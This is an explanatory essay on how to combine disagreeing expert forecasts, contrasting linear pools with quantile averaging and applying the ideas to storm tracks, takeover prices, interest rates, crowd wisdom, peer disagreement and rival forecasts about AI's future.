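| Chance of a value between −1 and 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 68% |

Both averages have a mean of 0. The linear pool has two peaks, close to −2 and 2, with a dip between them. The quantile average is a single normal curve centred on 0. The experts agreed that the answer probably wasn't between −1 and 1, but quantile averaging makes that range the most likely one.

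The linear pool's variance of 5 is the experts' own variance of 1 plus 4 from the distance between their means. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the quantile average's variance doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are, and is never larger than the average of their individual variances. If the two means moved to −20 and 20, the linear pool's variance would rise to 401, but the quantile average would stay the same, with a 68% chance of a value between −1 and 1.

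For two normal curves of equal width, the logarithmic pool gives the same single curve as quantile averaging.

### How far apart do two experts have to be?

A linear pool of two different forecasts doesn't always have two peaks. If the forecasts are normal curves with equal weight and the same standard deviation, the pool has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

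To see why, put the means at −d and d and call the standard deviation σ. The height of the pooled curve at x is proportional to

exp(−x² / 2σ²) × cosh(xd / σ²).

The curve is level wherever x = d × tanh(xd / σ²). The midpoint, x = 0, is always a solution. Since tanh is steepest at zero and flattens out on either side, there are two more solutions only if the right-hand side rises faster than x at zero, which requires d²/σ² > 1, or d > σ. Those two solutions are then the peaks, and the midpoint is the bottom of the dip between them. So the curve has two peaks only if the distance between the means, 2d, is larger than 2σ.

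Just beyond that threshold the dip is shallow:

| Distance between the means | Height at the midpoint, compared with the peaks |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 standard deviations | One peak only |
| 2.5 | 87% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 2% |

Unequal weights raise the threshold. If one expert has three times the other's weight, the means must be about 2.8 standard deviations apart before the smaller peak appears. Two experts can therefore disagree a good deal and still produce a pool with one broad peak, so a chart of the pool won't show that they disagree.

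Some methods compromise between the two. On a chart of cumulative probabilities, the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging horizontally. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, average along a slanted line, at any angle from 0° (horizontal) to 90° (vertical). When they combine two normal curves whose means are three standard deviations apart, the result has two peaks only at angles above about 85°, which is very close to a pure linear pool. The exact angle depends on the units of the chart.

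### Half a catastrophe

Quantile averaging the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts requires the scores, which run from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". The table lists both forecasts from the worst percentiles to the best.

| Percentiles | Optimist | Pessimist | Average score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 2% |
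| 3 to 15 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 12% |
| 15 to 40 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 40 to 60 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 20% |
| 60 to 80 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 20% |
| 80 to 86 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 6% |
| 86 to 90 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 | 4% |
| 90 to 100 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 10% |

The result puts 65% of the probability on scores from −0.5 to 0.5. Catastrophe gets 1%, although one expert gave it 1% and the other 60%. The mean is 0.125, the same as for the linear pool, so comparing only the means would not reveal the difference.

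The average is −2 only at percentiles where both experts' forecasts are −2, and the optimist's forecast is −2 only for the first 1%. Quantile averaging therefore gives the worst outcome on a scale the lowest probability that any expert gives it. The same is true of the best outcome, which gets the pessimist's 10%. Adding ten more pessimists would not raise the 1%, but it would move much of the remaining probability to scores near −2.

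Those in-between scores are also misleading. The 20% at a score of 0 comes entirely from averaging the optimist's flourishing with the pessimist's extinction, so it doesn't represent a roughly neutral future. If extinction scored −10 instead of −2, the same 20% would sit at −4, a score that no outcome on the list has. The linear pool needs no scores because it doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

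Quantile averaging does preserve two peaks when all the experts have them in the same proportions. If everyone on a panel gives each extreme 45%, so does the average. But suppose one expert gives flourishing 70% and extinction 30%, another gives the reverse, and both rule out everything else. Both forecasts are at extinction for the lowest 30 percentiles and at flourishing for the highest 30. For the percentiles in between, one forecast is at extinction and the other is at flourishing, so quantile averaging puts 40% of the probability on the middle of the scale, which both experts consider impossible.

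### What happened when researchers compared the two

None of this shows which method forecasts better. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two on probability forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the average of the probabilities was overconfident or underconfident.

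Among the studies that Taylor and Meng review, two on electricity prices favour averaging probabilities, a third favours averaging quantiles, and one on wave heights finds little difference. Taylor and Meng conclude that the choice is best made by testing the methods on past data from the same application.

The largest test on expert judgement gave strong evidence against quantile averaging. Cooke, who devised the classical model of weighting experts by their performance on test questions, took 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields. He then calculated how well each way of combining their forecasts would have performed.

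| Measure | Quantile average | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, earned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in which a test rejects its accuracy at the 5% level | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Studies in which a test rejects its accuracy at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Average statistical accuracy | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Average informativeness | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

The earned weights are again tested on the same questions used to set them. The comparison between the first two columns doesn't have this flaw, because neither method is fitted to the answers.

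Quantile averaging gave much narrower ranges than the equal-weight pool, and the truth fell outside them too often. But when accuracy is multiplied by informativeness in each study and the results are averaged, the two methods score almost the same, with 0.14 for quantile averaging and 0.15 for the equal-weight pool. Quantile averaging's 0.14 combines very high scores in some studies with very low scores in others.

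In two of the studies, some of the experts' 90% ranges didn't overlap at all, yet the quantile average performed very differently in each. In the study Cooke labels "IQearn", it had a respectable accuracy score of 0.45, against 0.70 for the equal-weight pool. In "puig-oil", it scored about 2 in 10 billion, against 0.88 for the pool. The scores differed because of where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges. Cooke looked for features that would predict a poor score, such as the number of experts, but found only weak relationships. An organiser who averages the quantiles of a divided panel therefore can't reliably tell beforehand whether the result will be accurate.

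The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. Professional economic forecasters follow the same published data, so their curves probably overlap a lot. If they do, it matters less that quantile averaging ignores the distance between them. Experts on Cooke's panels often gave ranges that were too narrow and far apart, which seems closer to the disagreement about AI.

Cooke also describes a task for which quantile averaging is appropriate. Experts have estimated how widely a plume of pollution will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and somebody needs an estimate for 15 km. If uncertainty grows with distance, the estimate for 15 km should be less uncertain than the one for 20 km, but a linear pool of the two forecasts could be more uncertain. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast between the two. However, the plume forecasts are about different places and can both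 be correct, while forecasts of extinction and of flourishing are about the same future, and at most one of those outcomes can happen.

### Can the linear pool be too wide?

The main complaint about the linear pool is that it exaggerates uncertainty. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if every expert's forecasts have the right amount of spread, any linear pool of different forecasts is too spread out.

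For example, suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One expert sees the first part and another sees the second. Each correctly gives a normal curve centred on the part they have seen, with a variance of 1 for the part they haven't. The linear pool has an average variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the distance between the two means. Yet the average squared error of its mean is only 0.5. The experts' means differ because they know different things, but pooling adds that difference to the variance as if it were further uncertainty. The quantile average, with a variance of 1, is also too wide, but less so.

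In practice the extra width often helps. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that individual forecasts are frequently too narrow, which helps to explain why linear pools work well. Of Cooke's 530 experts, for example, only 140 passed the 5% test of statistical accuracy on their own.

The complaint is also weaker the further apart the experts are. Suppose two forecasters always give a standard deviation of 1 and are both right about their own uncertainty, so each has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1. The distance between their means is the difference between their errors, so its typical size can't be more than 2. Two forecasters with the right amount of spread therefore can't regularly be more than two standard deviations apart, which is also the distance at which two peaks first appear. If their errors are unrelated, they will be at least four standard deviations apart on only about one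 question in 200.

Two experts who are habitually that far apart can't both be well calibrated, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. At least one is too sure of a wrong view. This could easily happen when experts hold conflicting theories about what causes the outcome. If one of the two is right and nobody can tell which, the linear pool has exactly the right width and should have both peaks. On a single question with no track record, such as the long-run effect of AI, the distance could in principle be bad luck, but overconfidence is the more natural explanation.

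### A storm with two tracks and a share with two prices

Weather services run a forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and call the collection of runs an ensemble. Usually the forecast tracks of a storm spread out around the average track, which is a good guide. Sometimes the tracks split into separate groups. In June 2012, some forecasts had Tropical Storm Debby moving west across the Gulf of Mexico towards Texas, and others had it moving north-east to Florida. An average track would have reached the coast somewhere in between, but the storm went to Florida.

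The average of a two-peaked forecast can be misleading. Suppose half the runs in an ensemble bring a storm ashore around 300 km west of a city and half around 300 km east of it, with a standard deviation of 75 km within each group. The average track goes through the city, but the ensemble gives only a 0.4% chance of landfall within 100 km of it, compared with 41% for a town 300 km to the west. Averaging the quantiles of the two groups instead would put the chance for the city at 82%.

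Share prices during a takeover have the same structure. In January 2022 Microsoft offered 95 dollars a share for the games company Activision Blizzard. The shares closed at about 82 dollars on the day of the announcement, up from about 65 before it. Hardly anyone can have expected them to end up worth 82 dollars, because shareholders would receive 95 if the deal went through and the price would probably fall back if it failed. The deal closed in October 2023 at 95 dollars a share.

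The 82 dollars was still a reasonable price. If failure would have returned the shares to 65, then, ignoring interest and risk, 82 is the expected value when the deal has about a 57% chance of success, since (82 − 65) / (95 − 65) ≈ 0.57. An investor deciding whether to buy can use that expected value. Someone who wants to know what will happen to the company needs the two outcomes and their probabilities, which can't be worked out from the price alone. The same 82 dollars would imply a chance of only 35% if the shares would have been worth 75 after a failed deal, and 71% if they would have been worth 50.

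### One interest rate for two extremes

A takeover price moves in opposite directions for good and bad news, but the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) may rise whether people expect an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that either expectation gives people less reason to save. People have little need to put money aside if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead by then. If they save less, borrowers must pay more to attract savings.

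The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / s.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and s measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A risk of extinction raises ρ. Chow and colleagues set ρ to 1% and s to 1, so the interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%, their benchmark for an AI boom.

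People don't know which future they will get, so the rate depends on how much they value an extra dollar in each possible one. With s equal to 1, if someone's consumption grows by g, an extra dollar is worth 1/(1 + g) as much to them as before. After extinction it is worth nothing. If growth is otherwise 1%, a 10% chance of 30% growth over the next year raises the one-year rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. A 2.2% chance of extinction within the year raises it by the same amount, so the rate alone doesn't show whether investors have become more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction.

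At the furthest extremes, catastrophe and utopia could have the same effect on the value of a bond. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) notes that a bond's future payment could be worthless to investors either because humanity is extinct or because everybody already has unlimited consumption.

The risk of a catastrophe that people survive has the opposite effect and lowers the interest rate. If the 2.2% chance were of a 30% fall in consumption instead of extinction, the rate would drop to about 1.0%, because people would want savings to fall back on. Andrews and Farboodi make the same distinction between extinction and disasters after which bonds still pay. Hopes of a boom and fears of a survivable disaster could therefore leave the interest rate unchanged.

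This possibility makes low rates harder to interpret. In an earlier post on the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. But a market that expected several very different futures might also produce an unremarkable rate. Chow and colleagues' formulas allow for this, since greater uncertainty about growth lowers the rate. They also note that a boom might not raise rates if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, or if new products keep extra money as valuable as ever. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

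Actual movements in interest rates have been just as hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that brought forward the date at which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI. In a simple model, the average fall around a release could be explained equally well by a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth or a drop of 0.098 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or abundance.

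Other models explain the falls differently. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that one typical person represents the whole economy. In his main calculation, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe one way this could happen, in which the gains go to owners of risky assets while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. If Maresca is right, it is uncertain whether a boom would raise or lower interest rates.

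A second indicator might help, but the obvious candidates also have problems. Chow and colleagues considered share prices, which ought to fall if investors expect extinction. A boom would raise companies' future profits, but also the interest rate used to discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Andrews and Farboodi suggest comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date. The ratio between those prices changes only with beliefs about futures in which money still has value. Money would have no value after extinction or under unlimited abundance, so the ratio can't distinguish the two.

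## When does the truth lie in the middle?

Whether the middle of a range of estimates is a good guess depends on why the estimates differ. The average of a storm's two possible tracks can run through a city that the storm will almost certainly miss, but on many other questions the average is a better guess than most of the individual estimates.

### Estimates on both sides of the truth

Jack Soll, who teaches management at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their guesses range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the correct answer is $69, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. A single student's guess is off by $45 on average. Averaging two students' guesses reduces the average error to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30.

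A short piece of algebra explains the improvement. Call the true value t and the two estimates a and b. The error of their average is

|(a + b)/2 − t| = |(a − t) + (b − t)| / 2 ≤ (|a − t| + |b − t|) / 2.

The expression on the right is the average of the two errors, which is also the expected error from choosing one of the estimates by tossing a coin. So averaging the estimates never does worse than the coin toss does on average. It does equally well if both estimates are too high or both are too low. If one is too high and the other too low, they bracket the truth and their errors partly cancel. The error from averaging is then smaller than the coin toss's expected error by the smaller of the two errors.

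Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example of each case, with a true value of 100:

| | Same side of the truth | Opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 110 and 120 | 110 and 80 |
| Errors | 10 and 20 | 10 and 20 |
| Expected error of a coin toss | 15 | 15 |
| Average estimate | 115 | 95 |
| Error of the average | 15 | 5 |

Beating a coin toss is a modest achievement. In the first case, someone who knew that the first person was the better judge would do best to say 110, but in the second case the average is closer to the truth than even the better judge's estimate. Herzog and Hertwig work out when averaging helps. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging in a second estimate improves on the first if the second lies between 70 and 110. The second estimate can therefore be up to three times as wrong as the first and still help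 if it errs in the opposite direction, but it has to be more accurate than the first if it errs in the same direction.

Averaging does better when measured by squared error. The squared error of the average of two estimates, a and b, is lower than their average squared error by (a − b)²/4, whether or not they bracket the truth. For 110 and 120, the average squared error is 250, and the squared error of the average is 225.

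Bracketing is less common than the bottle of nickels might suggest. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Two students' estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time, yet averaging pairs of estimates still reduced the error by about 7%. When students considered why their first answer might be wrong and then answered again, their two guesses bracketed the date 13.6% of the time, and averaging the guesses reduced the error by about 4%. Averaging reduced the error by almost nothing when students simply answered twice.

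More bracketing doesn't guarantee a better average. In one experiment in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, people made their second estimate from the perspective of someone who disagreed with them. This raised the bracketing rate from 21% to 36%, but averaging the two estimates brought no overall benefit, possibly because many second estimates overshot, landing more than three times as far from the truth as the first.

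### Why people distrust averages

Many people think that averaging only guarantees a mediocre answer. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) tested this belief in four experiments and introduced the term "bracketing" for estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. Participants reasoned from summary figures in one experiment, from particular estimates in another and in general terms in a third. In all three, many thought that averaging two estimates gains nothing over relying on one typical judge. People made this mistake less often when the judges bracketed the truth more often, or when the experimenters made the bracketing easier to see. The fourth experiment traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference.

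Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, found the same belief in a simpler test. They told 96 adults about five committee members who forecast attendance at a film series and missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how large an error to expect from averaging all five forecasts, 67 said 30. That is the worst possible result, and it requires all five forecasters to err in the same direction every time. If their errors were independent, bell-shaped and centred on zero, the average would miss by only about 15 people, which is better than every member except the best.

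People who don't trust averages usually try to pick the expert who is right. In one experiment that Mannes and colleagues describe, people who received advice kept their own estimate 36% of the time, switched to the adviser's 10% of the time, and came close to averaging the two 17.5% of the time. Picking the most accurate forecaster is hard even when you can see their track records. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters in a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. His forecasts of growth and inflation for the next half-year ranked 34th and 32nd.

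People also tend to see disagreement as a bad sign. In a study by Soll and two colleagues, people who saw only the expertise of four business consultants preferred a varied group. People who saw only the consultants' predictions trusted them more when the predictions were similar. Yet averaging is least likely to improve on any single prediction when the consultants all say the same thing.

The advice to look towards the middle corrects a real bias. It works best when several people of roughly similar skill estimate the same quantity, their mistakes go in different directions, and nobody can tell who is most accurate.

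### A yes-or-no event has no middle

The optimist gives catastrophe a 1% chance and the pessimist gives it 60%. The outcome can't lie between these estimates, because a catastrophe either happens, which counts as 1, or doesn't, which counts as 0. Both estimates therefore fall on the same side of the outcome, and the absolute error of their average equals the average of their absolute errors.

Averaging the two forecasts does reduce the squared error. The guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is (0.60 − 0.01)²/4 ≈ 0.087, using the formula (a − b)²/4 from the discussion of matching pools to scores. This improvement comes from hedging, and it would be just as large if one forecaster had the right theory of AI and the other was talking nonsense.

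Two forecasters' probabilities can fall on either side of the rate at which similar events happen. If it rains on 30% of days with a certain weather pattern, and one forecaster always says 20% and another 50%, their average of 35% is closer to 30% than either forecast is. This supports averaging the probabilities of people who forecast the weather every day. For a one-off event, the nearest equivalent to that rate is the probability that the available evidence best supports. The optimist's and pessimist's probabilities may well fall on either side of it, though nobody can check.

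Averaging works no better for predictions of the outcome itself, on a scale from worst to best. If the optimist predicts +2, the pessimist predicts −2, and the truth turns out to be +2, their errors are 0 and 4. The average prediction of 0 has an error of 2, the same as the expected error from picking one of the two forecasts at random. Averaging can improve on a random pick only if the truth can lie between the forecasts.

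### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation is the mistake of inferring that a claim is true, or probably true, because it lies between two opposing claims. If one engineer thinks a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry and another thinks it will collapse, their disagreement is not evidence that it will partly collapse. Unlike the case for averaging, the argument to moderation does not rest on any assumption about how the two errors arose.

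The midpoint between the lowest and highest forecasts also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose ten panelists each give a catastrophe a 5% chance, and an eleventh joins who says 99%. The midpoint rises from 5% to 52%, while the mean rises to 13.5% and the median stays at 5%. The panel ought to move if the newcomer knows something the others don't, but the midpoint moves just as far if the newcomer is badly informed.

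Anyone who knows that others will split the difference has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a man believes the chance is 20%, expects his opponent to say 1%, and knows that a committee will average the two. He can get the committee to 20% by saying 39%. His opponent can do little to offset this, because even an answer of zero would lower the average only to 19.5%. With small risks, a linear pool therefore gives more leverage to people who exaggerate upwards. A logarithmic pool gives more to people who exaggerate downwards, because it is sensitive to forecasts near zero. A journalist can also shift the middle, without anyone lying, by looking for the most colourful person on each side.

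The middle also depends on the units. Someone who wants a compromise between economic growth of 2% and 30% a year might choose 16%. At the two original rates, the economy doubles in 35 years or in 2.6 years. The average of those doubling times is just under 19 years, which is a growth rate of about 3.7%. Growth of 16% would be an economic revolution, while 3.7% would make for a good decade, and wanting a moderate estimate is no reason to prefer either.

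### When equals disagree

Philosophers have debated a simplified version of the problem. Two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, but they reach different conclusions. Once they learn that they disagree, how far should each move toward the other's view?

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal-weight view, which holds that people should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. Weatherson, a critic of the view, lists Richard Feldman and David Christensen among its other defenders. Weber explains that, on the standard interpretation, the view requires adopting the arithmetic mean of the two peers' credences, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

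The equal-weight view averages credences, not answers. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic add up the same restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $86 and the other $96. Each should now think the two totals are about equally likely, and neither should believe that the bill is $91. The equal-weight view therefore does not support the argument to moderation, although people often use "split the difference" to sum up both.

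Elga argues that rejecting the view has an absurd consequence. Suppose a woman disagrees with an equally able adviser on 100 questions, and each time stays 70% confident that she is right. She should then expect to have been right about 70 times, so she could conclude, without checking any answers, that she is the better judge.

Critics reply that the evidence itself still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one person sees this while her peer misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who reasoned well ends up no better off than the one who reasoned badly. On this view, her peer's opinion is further evidence, because it shows that she might have made a mistake, but it doesn't cancel the evidence she began with. How far she should move towards her peer depends on how strong each kind of evidence is. If dozens of independent peers all said 80%, their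 opinions could outweigh nearly everything else.

The main question is whether judging the evidence correctly helps people who can't tell that they have. Someone who misreads the evidence feels just as entitled to stand firm. The critics' point seems right about what the evidence supports, but it gives little practical guidance to two people who both feel sure, and even less to an outsider. A reader who has never worked through the arguments about AI has no judgement of her own to defend, so if two experts look equally competent to her, giving their credences equal weight is a natural place to start.

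Another objection is that the equal-weight view would leave people undecided about almost everything interesting, since clever and well-informed friends disagree about most of it. Elga denies this. One reply is that the standard for counting someone as a peer is demanding. Two AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe usually also disagree about how fast AI is improving, how companies behave and which evidence matters, so each may have reasons to doubt that the other judges such matters equally well. This reply avoids the indecision, but it makes it easy to dismiss an opponent for holding views that tend to accompany the disputed one.

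The view also runs into trouble when people disagree about the view itself. Weatherson points out that able philosophers reject it. A supporter who applies it to that disagreement has to become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that views requiring people to give ground on everything, including how to handle disagreement, can lead to incoherent advice. He recommends giving ground on many matters but not on how to handle disagreement. It is hard to see how anyone could follow a rule for handling disagreement if they abandoned it whenever somebody disagreed with it, so the exemption seems necessary even though it sounds like special pleading.

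Equal-weight averaging can also be too moderate. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a family of rules under which agreement can push a credence beyond everyone's original figure, an effect they call synergy. In the simplest rule for a yes-or-no question, people multiply their odds. If two people each give a claim an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If one says 80% and the other 60%, the combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%, which is higher than either estimate even though the two people disagree.

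As with the multiplicative pool, this makes sense if both people started at 50% and found separate evidence. The second person's 60% is then a weak reason to believe the claim, and the first person should add it to her own stronger reasons instead of treating it as a correction. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, this rule amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own. AI researchers share so much of their evidence that synergy between them is probably small, but the possibility of synergy still counts against any claim that the truth must lie between the experts.

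### Can anyone stand between two theories of AI?

Two widely read forecasts about AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and machines soon become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They expect large effects spread over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly however capable the software becomes.

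In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise against looking for a position between the two, as readers naturally did. They argue that each forecast depends on a coherent account of what causes what, so mixing parts of both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

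It is easy to show that this danger is real. Dietrich and List describe a committee on climate change with three questions before it. Will greenhouse gases pass a certain threshold? Would passing it make Arctic summers ice-free? Will Arctic summers be ice-free? Anyone who says yes to the first two must say yes to the third. Now suppose the committee has three members, each with a consistent set of answers, and it takes the majority view on every question:

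| | Gases pass the threshold | Passing it melts the summer ice | Ice-free summers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's story is impossible, even though each expert's own story makes sense. Someone who takes a moderate position on each question about AI separately can end up with an impossible story too. She might agree with *AI 2027* that machines will soon far outdo people at research, and with *AI as Normal Technology* that the economy will grow at an ordinary pace, without explaining why such capable machines would change the economy so little.

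But the objection doesn't apply if the committee divides its probability among the experts' complete stories without merging their contents. If each story gets one third, passing the threshold gets 67%, the melting effect gets 67%, ice-free summers get 33%, and the impossible combination gets zero, so the mixture is consistent. In the same way, someone can give a 30% chance to *AI 2027*'s theory, 50% to the normal-technology theory, and 20% to the possibility that neither is right. The 30% is her probability that the theory is right, not a prediction of how explosive AI will be.

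The remark about being wrong wholesale supports this way of holding beliefs. If a theory is likely to be either largely right or largely wrong, the futures in which it is half right deserve little probability, and a reader who isn't sure of the theory should have a forecast with two peaks. The 20% for "neither" also matters, because two teams that both write persuasively can easily make readers think one of them must be correct.

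Narayanan and Kapoor's account is also compatible with a mixed view. Their economic argument is about barriers to adoption. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. They say these arguments barely overlap, so it is coherent to accept one and doubt the other. A person could thus expect both slow economic change and a serious danger that people lose control of some AI systems. This view draws on both camps and is still consistent, since adoption can be slow in most industries while a dangerous failure happens in one of them.

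Relying on different experts for different topics needs care, however. Suppose the optimist gives flourishing a 60% chance and the pessimist gives extinction a 60% chance. Someone who trusts only the optimist about flourishing and only the pessimist about extinction then has probabilities that add up to 120%. Dietrich and List point out that weighting experts differently for different events can break the rules of probability in this way. It is safer to divide a forecast into steps and ask the relevant specialists about each one.

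### Middle paths that have a cause

An intermediate scenario becomes credible when there is a reason events would stop there. A reader's comment on Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives a good example. AI systems automate 60 to 70% of the work in AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, but people remain essential for the ideas that open up new approaches. Research speeds up because people can concentrate on those ideas, but it doesn't accelerate uncontrollably because the ideas still come at a human pace. This is a third theory with its own bottleneck, and it can be right even if AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology are both wrong. It deserves its own share of probability, which shouldn't be raised or lowered just because the scenario lies between two famous forecasts.

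The comment appears under a joint statement the two teams published in November 2025. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The teams also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology before strong AGI, and that the world wouldn't be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

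Given the last two points, much of the teams' disagreement is about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon. They largely agree on what the world would look like if it did and if it didn't. A reader who averages their probabilities gets a coherent forecast with two peaks, one for each world. If she instead averages the two worlds, she gets a future that neither team expects.

The statement leaves much unsettled. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that companies will build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They expect it to need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They accept that there might be a gradual route on which their framework would stay useful, but they consider its end point too distant to plan for. The *AI 2027* team thinks that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spends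 a long time matching top people at many jobs but not all. Both qualifications describe paths between the original forecasts, and each comes with a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that *AI as Normal Technology* may already be the middle ground for readers who want a moderate view. They argue that it counts as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. Their expectations about jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists who study the subject predict. They may be right about where they stand, but that has no bearing on whether their theory is true. They look sceptical compared with *AI 2027* but aggressive compared with economists who expect little change. Someone who always chose the middle position would first have to choose which forecasts to compare, and could probably make any view look moderate through that choice.

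### Should rival models be combined at all?

Some researchers who collect expert forecasts about the climate think even a mixture can hide too much. The climate scientist David Keith argued in 1996 that combining experts' judgements is often inappropriate when the experts disagree about how the system works. Granger Morgan, who has spent decades interviewing experts for public policy, made a similar case in 2014. They would rather report each expert's forecast separately and see whether the policy conclusion changes with the expert.

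Experts aren't a random sample of possible theories, so the share of a panel that holds a theory isn't the probability that the theory is true. A combined curve may also describe nobody's view, and a single pooled number leaves out information that a reader needs. Dietrich and List imagine three climate experts who give an event probabilities of 30, 50 and 70%, for a linear pool of 50%. Three experts who all said 50% would produce the same pool, and so would a panel divided evenly between 0% and 100%. Everyone on the panel that agrees on 50% thinks the matter is uncertain, whereas everyone on the divided panel is certain, and a single well-chosen observation might show which side has the wrong model.

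The usual reply is that somebody has to combine the forecasts in the end. A minister who receives two reports can still choose only one policy, and if the experts' organiser doesn't state weights for the forecasts, the minister will supply her own, probably without noticing. Research on advice suggests this may go badly, because people who see conflicting estimates often pick the person who seems most expert, and they can mistake confidence and talkativeness for expertise.

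The reply shows that a decision needs weights, but not that the panel's organiser should choose them or that readers should see only the result. Printing each expert's forecast next to an equally weighted pool takes very little effort and lets readers substitute their own weights. It also fits Dietrich and List's distinction between a compromise, which members adopt only when they speak for the group, and a consensus, which they come to believe themselves. A panel of climate scientists or AI researchers can endorse a pooled forecast as a compromise while every member still thinks it is wrong.

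Keith and Morgan's advice is most persuasive when nobody has a defensible basis for the weights. An equally weighted pool of two theories then mainly reflects the organiser's decision to weight them equally. Even so, dividing credence equally is often less arbitrary than the usual alternative, full confidence in one theory.

### Telling noise from rival models

A practical test is to imagine giving the two forecasters much more information of the kind they already use. If their estimates would converge somewhere in between, they share a model and differ because their inputs are noisy, so the middle is a good estimate. If each would keep explaining the new information in their own way until some decisive event proved one of them wrong, they have rival models, and a mixture of their forecasts is a better summary than the middle.

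A second check is whether the quantity could take a value halfway between the estimates, and whether anyone can explain what would cause it to.

| Disagreement | Likely source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two guesses at the money in a bottle | Noisy estimates of one quantity | Average the guesses |
| $86 or $96 for the same restaurant bill | One or both made a slip | Divide credence between the answers, then add again |
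| Next year's inflation, from economists with similar models | Mostly noise | Average the forecasts |
| Growth of 2% or 30% a year after advanced AI | Rival theories of what limits growth | Keep both forecasts, with a probability for each |
| Strong AGI in 2030, 2033 or 2035, from the *AI 2027* authors | Different inputs to similar theories | Average the dates |

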